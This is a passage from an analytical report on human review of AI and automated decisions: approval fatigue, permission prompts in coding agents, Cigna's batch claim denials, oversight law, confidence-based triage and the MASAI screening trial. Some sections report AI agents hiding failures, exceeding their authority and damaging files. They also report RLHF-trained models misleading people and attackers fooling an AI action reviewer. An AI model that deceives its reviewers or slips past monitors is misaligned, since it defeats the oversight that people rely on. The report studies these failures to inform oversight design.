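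In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues looked for a similar decline in code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in public GitHub projects, and put each person's reviews in chronological order. Between the first tenth of the reviews and the last tenth, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. (Both figures are low because many reviews contain only comments.) The average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes became half as common.

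Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so these reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had gained justified trust would approve more while inspecting just as closely, but these reviewers also commented less.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers also have less to comment on when code improves. The researchers did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and all four agents they compared received updates during the period. They found that approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, which is some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give the agent clearer instructions, and so received better code. The median time from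 opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this may mean only that requests waited longer in the queue.

### When the machine answers first

Fatigue and habituation take time to develop, but automation bias can affect a fresh reviewer on the first item. For example, a radiologist shows automation bias if they notice a faint bright patch on a head scan but dismiss it because the software found no bleeding. Anchoring acts earlier. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An anchored radiologist starts from "no bleeding" and may never look closely enough to notice the patch.

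Some deference to a machine is reasonable. If the software is right about 95% of scans, a radiologist who ignored its verdict would make more mistakes. Automation bias begins when people give the verdict more weight than the software's record justifies.

Mitchell and colleagues also collect reports of shortcuts that people use instead of checking. Some readers take fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. Many programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment seem to have made that last assumption. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and are often right.

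A permission prompt can easily anchor the user to the action the agent has already chosen. The user may not have considered any other action and only has to agree. Refusing takes more thought, because the user needs a reason and perhaps a better idea.

### Pressure to keep work moving

A refusal also takes time and affects the reviewer immediately. The task stops, the agent needs new instructions, and a colleague may be waiting for the result. The harm from a missed error comes later and often falls on someone else. In the formula for the best threshold, a deadline raises *F* as the reviewer experiences it but doesn't change *M*, so even a reviewer who weighs the two carefully will reject less often.

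For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents, then surveyed another 115. Participants said time pressure affected how closely they examined an agent's work, as did trust, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a user may have clicked "allow" out of fatigue. The study relies on self-reports, so it cannot show how much a deadline reduces scrutiny.

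Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent ran without asking for approval, often because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" setting that allows every action. Without that setting, users could face hundreds of prompts in one session.

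In 31 cases the prompt did not make clear what the user was approving. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions. Someone who reads only the script's name can barely tell harmful scripts from harmless ones (a *d′* close to zero), however alert they are, and refusing more often would just block more harmless scripts. Because the researchers started from cases where damage had occurred, their figures do not show how often approvals go wrong. They do show that some failures blamed on tired users began with a prompt nobody could have judged.

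### One dangerous command per tester

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default for many Claude Code users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with an experiment on how well people review such prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

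Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% caught it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but the two figures come from different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at a random point, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts by then. If the timing was not random, the group that saw it late may have included more people who click quickly and could have been careless from the start. A stronger test would show each person several dangerous commands at different points, though they might guess the study's purpose after the first.

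The low catch rate at the start is harder to attribute to fatigue, because about five in six testers approved the command before the session could have tired them. Some may have brought the habit from earlier work with agents, and others may not have understood what the command would do. They also had little to lose, because the environment was built for the study. A programmer whose own files were at risk would probably take more care. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

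Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so we also can't tell whether they were bad at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones or were reluctant to refuse. If they refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts too, they were not telling the two kinds apart at all. If they refused only 0.5% of the harmless ones, their *d′* was about 1.5, and many of them probably had some suspicion they did not act on.

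Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) readily accepted that constant requests for confirmation do not produce safe behaviour, but wanted independent verification of the company's wider security claims. Some evidence from outside the company supports its finding about how people review prompts. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped its authority, a person had explicitly approved the action.

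### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The inference may be right, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. If 3% of the requested actions are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve exactly 97%. Worse reviewers can arrive at the same figure, as these invented examples of 1,000 prompts show:

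| Reviewer | Bad actions | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches 50%, with 0.5% false alarms | 50 | 25 | 5 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97% |

The first reviewer approves no bad actions, and the last approves 97. Judging a sample of the actions afterwards, or planting errors, would tell these reviewers apart.

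Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes a study of 157,000 clinical alerts, 52% of which clinicians dismissed. The researchers reviewed a sample and judged 53% of the dismissals clinically appropriate. Nearly half were not, so the problem is real, but it is about half as large as the dismissal rate suggests.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users are evidently willing to refuse the agent. Plans arrive less often, describe the intended work in ordinary language, and come when changing course is easy, all of which should encourage careful reading.

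The gap in rejection rates could mean that people read plans and click through permission prompts, but it could also arise because plans deserve rejection much more often. A user may reject a plan because it misses part of the request or because another approach seems better, while most permission prompts concern routine commands that give little reason to object.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped answering prompts, because it counts only the requests that still reach a person. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly.

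## What unexamined approval costs, and what the law asks of a reviewer

Rubber-stamping lets errors reach the people a decision affects. The reviewer may have to answer for mistakes they had no real chance of catching, and the organisation may drop other safeguards because it believes someone is checking. One American health insurer's handling of small claims shows how rubber-stamping can happen even when nobody is tired or distracted.

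### Denials signed in batches

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described a process that the insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. Software compares this list with the codes on a doctor's bill and, if they don't match, sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

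Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than seventy doctors over the two months.

One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials without a second review. Nobody knows how many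 of those were wrong, and the company would learn of few errors through appeals.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, careful review would have cost more than the denials saved. The savings depended on quick signatures, so the signatures can be explained without assuming that reviewers were tired.

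Cigna (2023) replied that the press had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments, which matches codes and uses neither AI nor an algorithm. In a longer statement, Cigna said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, takes place after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

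The 94% figure describes what the software does and doesn't measure how carefully doctors examined the rest. Cigna's stronger point is that if its policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, comparing the codes may settle the claim, and reading the file would change nothing. But the vitamin D case shows the file sometimes matters. A doctor's signature on the letter also gives patients reason to think a doctor has considered their case.

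Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The plaintiffs say their insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge found that Cigna could not read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only licensed doctors and other competent health professionals to deny care as unnecessary, and the judge reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

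The same order dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. Three of the six plaintiffs also dropped out, because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims and they had no evidence that it had. A fourth left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let the case proceed on behalf of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Under the schedule both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

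### Blaming the nearest person

One of Cigna's medical directors denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Even if she had spent 160 hours that month on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. No one could read patients' files at that rate, yet her signature was on the letter in the vitamin D case.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave a name to the position of such people. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC's page on Elish's work, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the system. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots failed to recover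 from the stall that followed. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also stresses the role of the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

Elish's concept does not excuse every careless reviewer. A reviewer who has the time and information to check an item but approves it unread bears some responsibility for the result. Blaming the reviewer is misplaced when the employer set a pace too fast for checking, or when a permission prompt hid what the command would do. Blame also does not always fall on the nearest person, since the California plaintiffs sued the company and not its doctors.

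### Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments often respond to concerns about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some prohibit fully automated decisions, while others require that staff be able to override the algorithm or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green's first objection is that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide this oversight, since they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice.

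His second objection is that officials who believe in the protection anyway may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have considered too dangerous, or ask less of the vendor. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions with software that is wrong in 5% of cases, and assumes that its staff will catch 80% of the errors. It expects 100 errors to get through, but if staff catch only 10%, 450 will. An agency that cancelled its audits because it trusted the reviewers would also have lost its best chance of finding out. When the harm comes to light, the vendor and the officials who chose the software can blame the employee who approved the decision.

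Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. It could adopt the system only after the public had a chance to examine and approve that justification.

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from bad working conditions, and that reviewers with time, competence and authority do improve decisions. Some evidence supports them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in an American county who used a risk score to help screen calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families and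 evidently used it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the advanced participants also repaired far more defects than the beginners.

This evidence doesn't separate the effects of time, competence and authority. The call screeners were not randomly assigned to better or worse conditions, and advanced programmers differ from beginners in many ways. Cigna's medical directors had medical training and could formally refuse a denial, but these were of little use without the time or the file, so reviewers probably need all of these conditions together. The reply is also partly compatible with Green's position, because if good conditions make review work, an agency that provides them should be able to produce the evidence he asks for.

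### Careless approvals as training data

The harm may also extend to later versions of the system. In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues argued that careless approvals could teach AI systems to produce work that is easy to approve. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how often users accept the results. If a tired reviewer accepts a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts this as success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which reviewers scrutinise even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers use approval as a measure of correctness and the two differ.

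A small invented model shows when the pressure changes direction. Imagine a reviewer who properly checks a share *q* of the outputs and approves those that are correct. The reviewer approves the rest if they look convincing. A plain style of answer is correct 90% of the time and looks convincing 60% of the time. A polished style is correct only 70% of the time but looks convincing 95% of the time. The approval rates are

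plain: 0.90*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*)

polished: 0.70*q* + 0.95(1 − *q*)

The two styles win approval equally often when *q* is about 64%, so a reviewer has to check more than that to reward the more accurate one. With *q* at 30%, the reviewer approves the polished style 88% of the time and the plain style 69%, although the plain style is right much more often.

Researchers have observed parts of this process. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and in which agents hid their failures, for example by inventing files they could not obtain. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing the mechanism in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with human feedback, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and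 people accepted wrong answers more often.

That experiment did not use approvals from people who had grown careless while supervising agents. The idea that such approvals have made any deployed agent harder to review is still conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and ran no experiment on it. Its strength would depend on how much weight developers give to users' clicks compared with tests or expert judgements, and companies rarely disclose that weighting. Developers also increasingly use feedback from AI models, which dilutes careless human approvals but, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, leaves human feedback less able to correct the system.

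### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and AI safety components in products such as machinery and medical devices. The Act divides this duty between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

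Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and providers can either build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

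Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The most specific rule on reviewers applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

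None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as hiring and credit, in August 2026, and to those in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

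Articles 14 and 26 list what reviewers must be able to do, but do not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general, which seldom address whether a person can realistically meet such requirements at each decision. Even if a provider supplies a stop button and a warning about automation bias, the deployer's trained staff could still approve nearly everything unread. A regulator could argue that such oversight is not "effective", but would need evidence of how the staff worked.

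### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Cigna describes PxDx as a program that only compares codes with a list written by people. Such a program would probably fall outside the AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules defined by people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, whether or not the software counts as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

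The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a person who signs off. Under the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), a decision still counts as solely automated if that person routinely applies the machine's result without any actual influence on it. Meaningful involvement requires the authority and competence to change the decision, and the person should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds would not meet this standard. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they describe rubber-stamping more directly than either law does.

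The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the article's reach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman denied a loan asked how it had calculated hers. SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was inadequate. The judges feared that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

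An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by placing a person after the machine. But the Court did not define how strong the reliance on the score must be, or what a bank employee would have to do to make the decision a human one. The rate at which the employee agrees with the score would not settle this, just as a 97% approval rate does not show how carefully users read permission prompts.

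Article 22 also allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A company can therefore automate openly and reserve its reviewers for people who object. This may produce better reviews than having them sign off on every case, but as Cigna's estimate of 5% suggests, most people may never ask.

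### No legal limit on caseload

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR set no maximum number of cases per reviewer and no minimum time per case. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The SCHUFA judgment does not address workload.

The law may still limit caseloads indirectly. If the relevant data in a typical case takes four minutes to read, a reviewer working seven hours can consider it in at most 105 cases a day. An employer who assigns 1,000 would struggle to claim that its reviewers consider all the relevant data, as the GDPR guidelines advise, or that they have the "necessary support" that the AI Act requires. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California reasoned similarly in a case against Cigna. The state law requires a competent professional to make the decision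 and sets no minimum time, but the judge concluded that an average of 1.2 seconds per decision, if proved, would leave no room for oversight.

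## Choosing which outputs a person must see

A reviewer with time for about a hundred cases a day cannot check a thousand, so the organisation has to choose which hundred a person will see. It can do this by comparing what a review costs with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that an item contains an error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *k* the cost of one review. Reviewing the item prevents an average loss of *p* × *L* × *c*, so it pays when

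*p* · *L* · *c* > *k*

Suppose 2% of items contain an error, an uncaught error costs $500, and a review costs $5 of someone's time. Without review, errors cost an average of $10 per item, so a reviewer must catch 50% of them to break even. A reviewer who catches 70% saves $7 per item, which is $2 more than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate for the testers in Anthropic's experiment, saves only $1.36, and the organisation would do better to skip the review.

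The rule omits the cost of false alarms. If the first reviewer also rejects 10% of correct items, and each of those rejections causes $25 of rework, false alarms add about $2.45 per item and the review costs more than it saves.

Which outputs are worth reviewing also depends on whose losses count. A wrongly denied claim leaves the patient with the bill but costs the insurer little if few patients appeal, and Cigna expected few to do so. An organisation that counts only its own losses will conclude that few reviews are worthwhile.

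Items also differ in risk, and an average hides this. Suppose that in 1,000 items with the costs above, 100 have a 15.5% chance of error and the other 900 have a 0.5% chance. The average is still 2%. With a reviewer who catches 70% of errors, the possible policies compare as follows:

| Items reviewed | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
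| The 100 riskiest | $500 | $5,425 | $4,925 |
| The other 900 | $4,500 | $1,575 | −$2,925 |

Reviewing every output gives a net saving, but reviewing only the riskiest tenth saves more than twice as much. The real advantage may be larger, because people tend to catch a higher share of errors when errors are common.

### Sorting by the model's confidence

To find the risky tenth, an organisation must estimate *p* for each item before anyone checks it. It could base this estimate on the AI system's own confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Skilled human raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used those labels as the answer key.

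An AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded any runs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 31 out of 50 valid runs agreed, the confidence was 0.62.

Paid crowd workers also rated every sentence without seeing the AI's work. The researchers had not selected them for fact-checking skill. Each sentence received five or six usable ratings on average, and the majority decided.

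The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority about 80.6%. Judging by those averages, people had nothing to add. The picture changes when the sentences are split at a confidence of 0.62 (the second row follows from the other two by arithmetic):

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
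| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Jain and colleagues let people decide the 280 doubtful sentences and accepted the AI's verdict on the other 1,638. People got about 80 wrong and the AI got about 125 wrong, for a total of 205 errors in 1,918 sentences, or 89.3% correct. The AI alone made about 236 errors, so triage reduced the total by roughly 30.

Those 30 corrections took roughly 60 hours of rating, or two hours for each error removed. The 280 sentences received about 1,540 ratings, and the crowd workers averaged 25 an hour. By the cost rule, that effort is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong verdict outweighs two hours of a rater's pay. Having people rate all 1,918 sentences would have taken nearly seven times as long and produced a worse result.

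The gain may also be smaller on new data, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone, so the benefit did not depend on one exact value. In a later round, more practised raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% with the same threshold, but they rated the same set of sentences.

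### When confidence is a useful guide

Triage of this kind works only if errors are more common when the model's confidence is lower. That is enough for ranking items, but the cost rule needs an actual value for *p*, which will be wrong if the model is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, for example. DeepMind's fact-checker was fairly well calibrated.

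People must also make different mistakes from the machine's. Sentences that were difficult for the AI were harder for people too, but people's accuracy fell by much less. If it had fallen to 60%, sending them the doubtful sentences would have added work without any benefit. An organisation therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the items it plans to send them, since their average accuracy on all items can overstate or understate it.

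The best threshold for human review can change after launch, so it needs rechecking. A new model may be more accurate but worse calibrated, or users may start asking about subjects the model has not been tested on. Reviewers also improve with practice.

### Confident errors that nobody sees

More than half of the AI's errors, about 125 of 236, were among the 1,638 verdicts that the researchers accepted without human review. Agreement between repeated runs measures a model's consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If every web page it finds gives the same incorrect date for a treaty, all 50 runs may confirm that date.

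Raising the threshold would send more of these errors to people, but people would not necessarily correct them. On the confident sentences, the human majority was wrong about 18% of the time and the AI about 8%, so people would have fixed some of the AI's errors but introduced more of their own. To reduce the errors in this group, the organisation would need better reviewers or better evidence.

Triage can also make the problem harder to notice. Reviewers see only doubtful items, so they learn how the AI fails when it is unsure but not when it is confident. If only the 280 reviewed sentences had known answers, a manager could report that people were correcting the AI's mistakes and have no estimate of the 125 errors that remained.

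### Checking a random sample

An organisation can estimate how many errors it has missed by thoroughly checking a random sample of accepted items. With 125 errors among 1,638 sentences, a random sample of 100 would contain seven or eight errors on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in 2,000.

Suppose the sample contains eight errors. The usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate then runs from about 4% to 15%, which means between 67 and 246 errors among all the accepted sentences. That is too imprecise for small adjustments, but precise enough to disprove a claim that confident verdicts are 99% reliable. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the width of the interval.

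The sample has to be random. Complaints reveal only the errors that someone noticed and took the trouble to report, and a reviewer who picks items that look odd will miss mistakes in fluent output. The people who check the sample must also be more accurate than the process they are checking. DeepMind's crowd workers would have been a poor choice, because they would have been wrong most of the time when they disagreed with the AI's confident verdicts.

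A random check often fails the cost rule on its own, since accepted items seldom contain errors. It is useful because it reveals something about the other items. If most of the errors in a sample concern recent events, for instance, the organisation can start sending all claims about recent events to a person, whatever the model's confidence.

Random sampling is much weaker against rare disasters. If a sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 items with no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 49 errors among the 1,638. To show that an AI agent destroys important data less than once in 10,000 actions, someone would have to check about 30,000 actions and find no such case. For errors that serious, an organisation needs a rule for choosing what to review that does not depend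 on how often the errors happen.

### Stakes and reversibility

Triage by confidence uses only *p*, but the cost rule multiplies *p* by *L*. A $20,000 payment with a 1% chance of going to the wrong account has an expected loss of $200. A formatting choice with a 40% chance of being wrong may have an expected loss of only a few cents. Triage by confidence alone would send the formatting choice to a person and let the payment go through without review.

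An action that someone can undo has a smaller *L*. If an agent mistakenly moves a file to a recycling bin, restoring it takes a minute, but if the agent erases the file permanently, the loss may be the file's full value. Delaying emails by ten minutes or keeping daily backups therefore reduces the number of actions that need approval. This works only if somebody notices the mistake in time to undo it.

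Anthropic used a similar idea when it graded harmful actions by coding agents from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own computer scored 0 because it is fully reversible. Deleting rows from a live product's database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

An agent needs a way to tell which actions are serious before it takes them. Fixed rules are predictable, and users can write them in advance. For example, a user can let the agent read files but make it ask before sending anything over the internet. But users under pressure write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had nearly as permissive rules, such as allowing any command that starts Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data, the agent could do almost anything under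 that rule without asking.

### Approving plans and batches

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. If a task takes sixty commands and the user spends ten seconds reviewing each one, the review takes ten minutes, which is longer than it would take to read a one-page plan carefully. The plan also shows whether the agent has misunderstood the request, which is hard to see from commands that each look reasonable.

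An agent can still make a mistake while carrying out a good plan, or depart from it. Users can get most of the benefit of reviewing both the plan and every command by approving the plan and having the software stop the agent only when it goes beyond that plan or is about to do something irreversible. If the plan is to edit one folder, for instance, the software can block changes anywhere else until the user agrees.

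Reviewing outputs in batches saves time when one check can settle many items. If an agent has renamed fifty files by a single rule, a reviewer who reads the rule and checks five of the results learns a good deal about the other forty-five. Checking five of fifty insurance claims from different patients reveals much less about the rest, because each claim may be wrong for its own reasons. If each claim has a 2% chance of error, there is a 64% chance that the batch contains at least one error. A reviewer who opens five claims at random has only a 10% chance of opening any particular faulty one.

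### Automated approval with escalation

Another option is to let software make the routine decisions and pass the difficult ones to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. When it tries to do something outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent approves or rejects the action based on the user's request and the likely harm.

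In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions, so only three reached the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Trębacz and colleagues say interruptions typically fall by a factor of roughly 200, though this depends on the task and on how users set up the sandbox.

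That number measures how much of the user's attention the system saves, and it would improve if the AI reviewer approved everything. The user sees only the actions that the reviewer rejected, so they miss any harmful action it wrongly approved, just as confident errors go unseen in fact-checking. A person could look for such cases by checking a sample of the 713 approvals.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security. In tests, human and AI attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. A model that hid its intentions could also make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

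In Claude Code, the equivalent system goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Both companies were describing their own products, and an organisation cannot tell from either reduction in interruptions how much harm its own agents could do.

### MASAI, a randomised trial of triage

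The strongest evidence on triage comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read the images. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

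*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

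| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers matter most for judging triage, because some of them were present at screening and everyone missed them. The trial met its aim of showing that their rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. The rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so Gommers and colleagues did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

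AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI support. Finding them early may spare some women a more advanced disease, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which eases this concern. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased most.

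The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from triage, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists displayed these marks after their own first reading. Workload fell because most examinations went to one reader, but the marks may explain many of the extra cancers detected.

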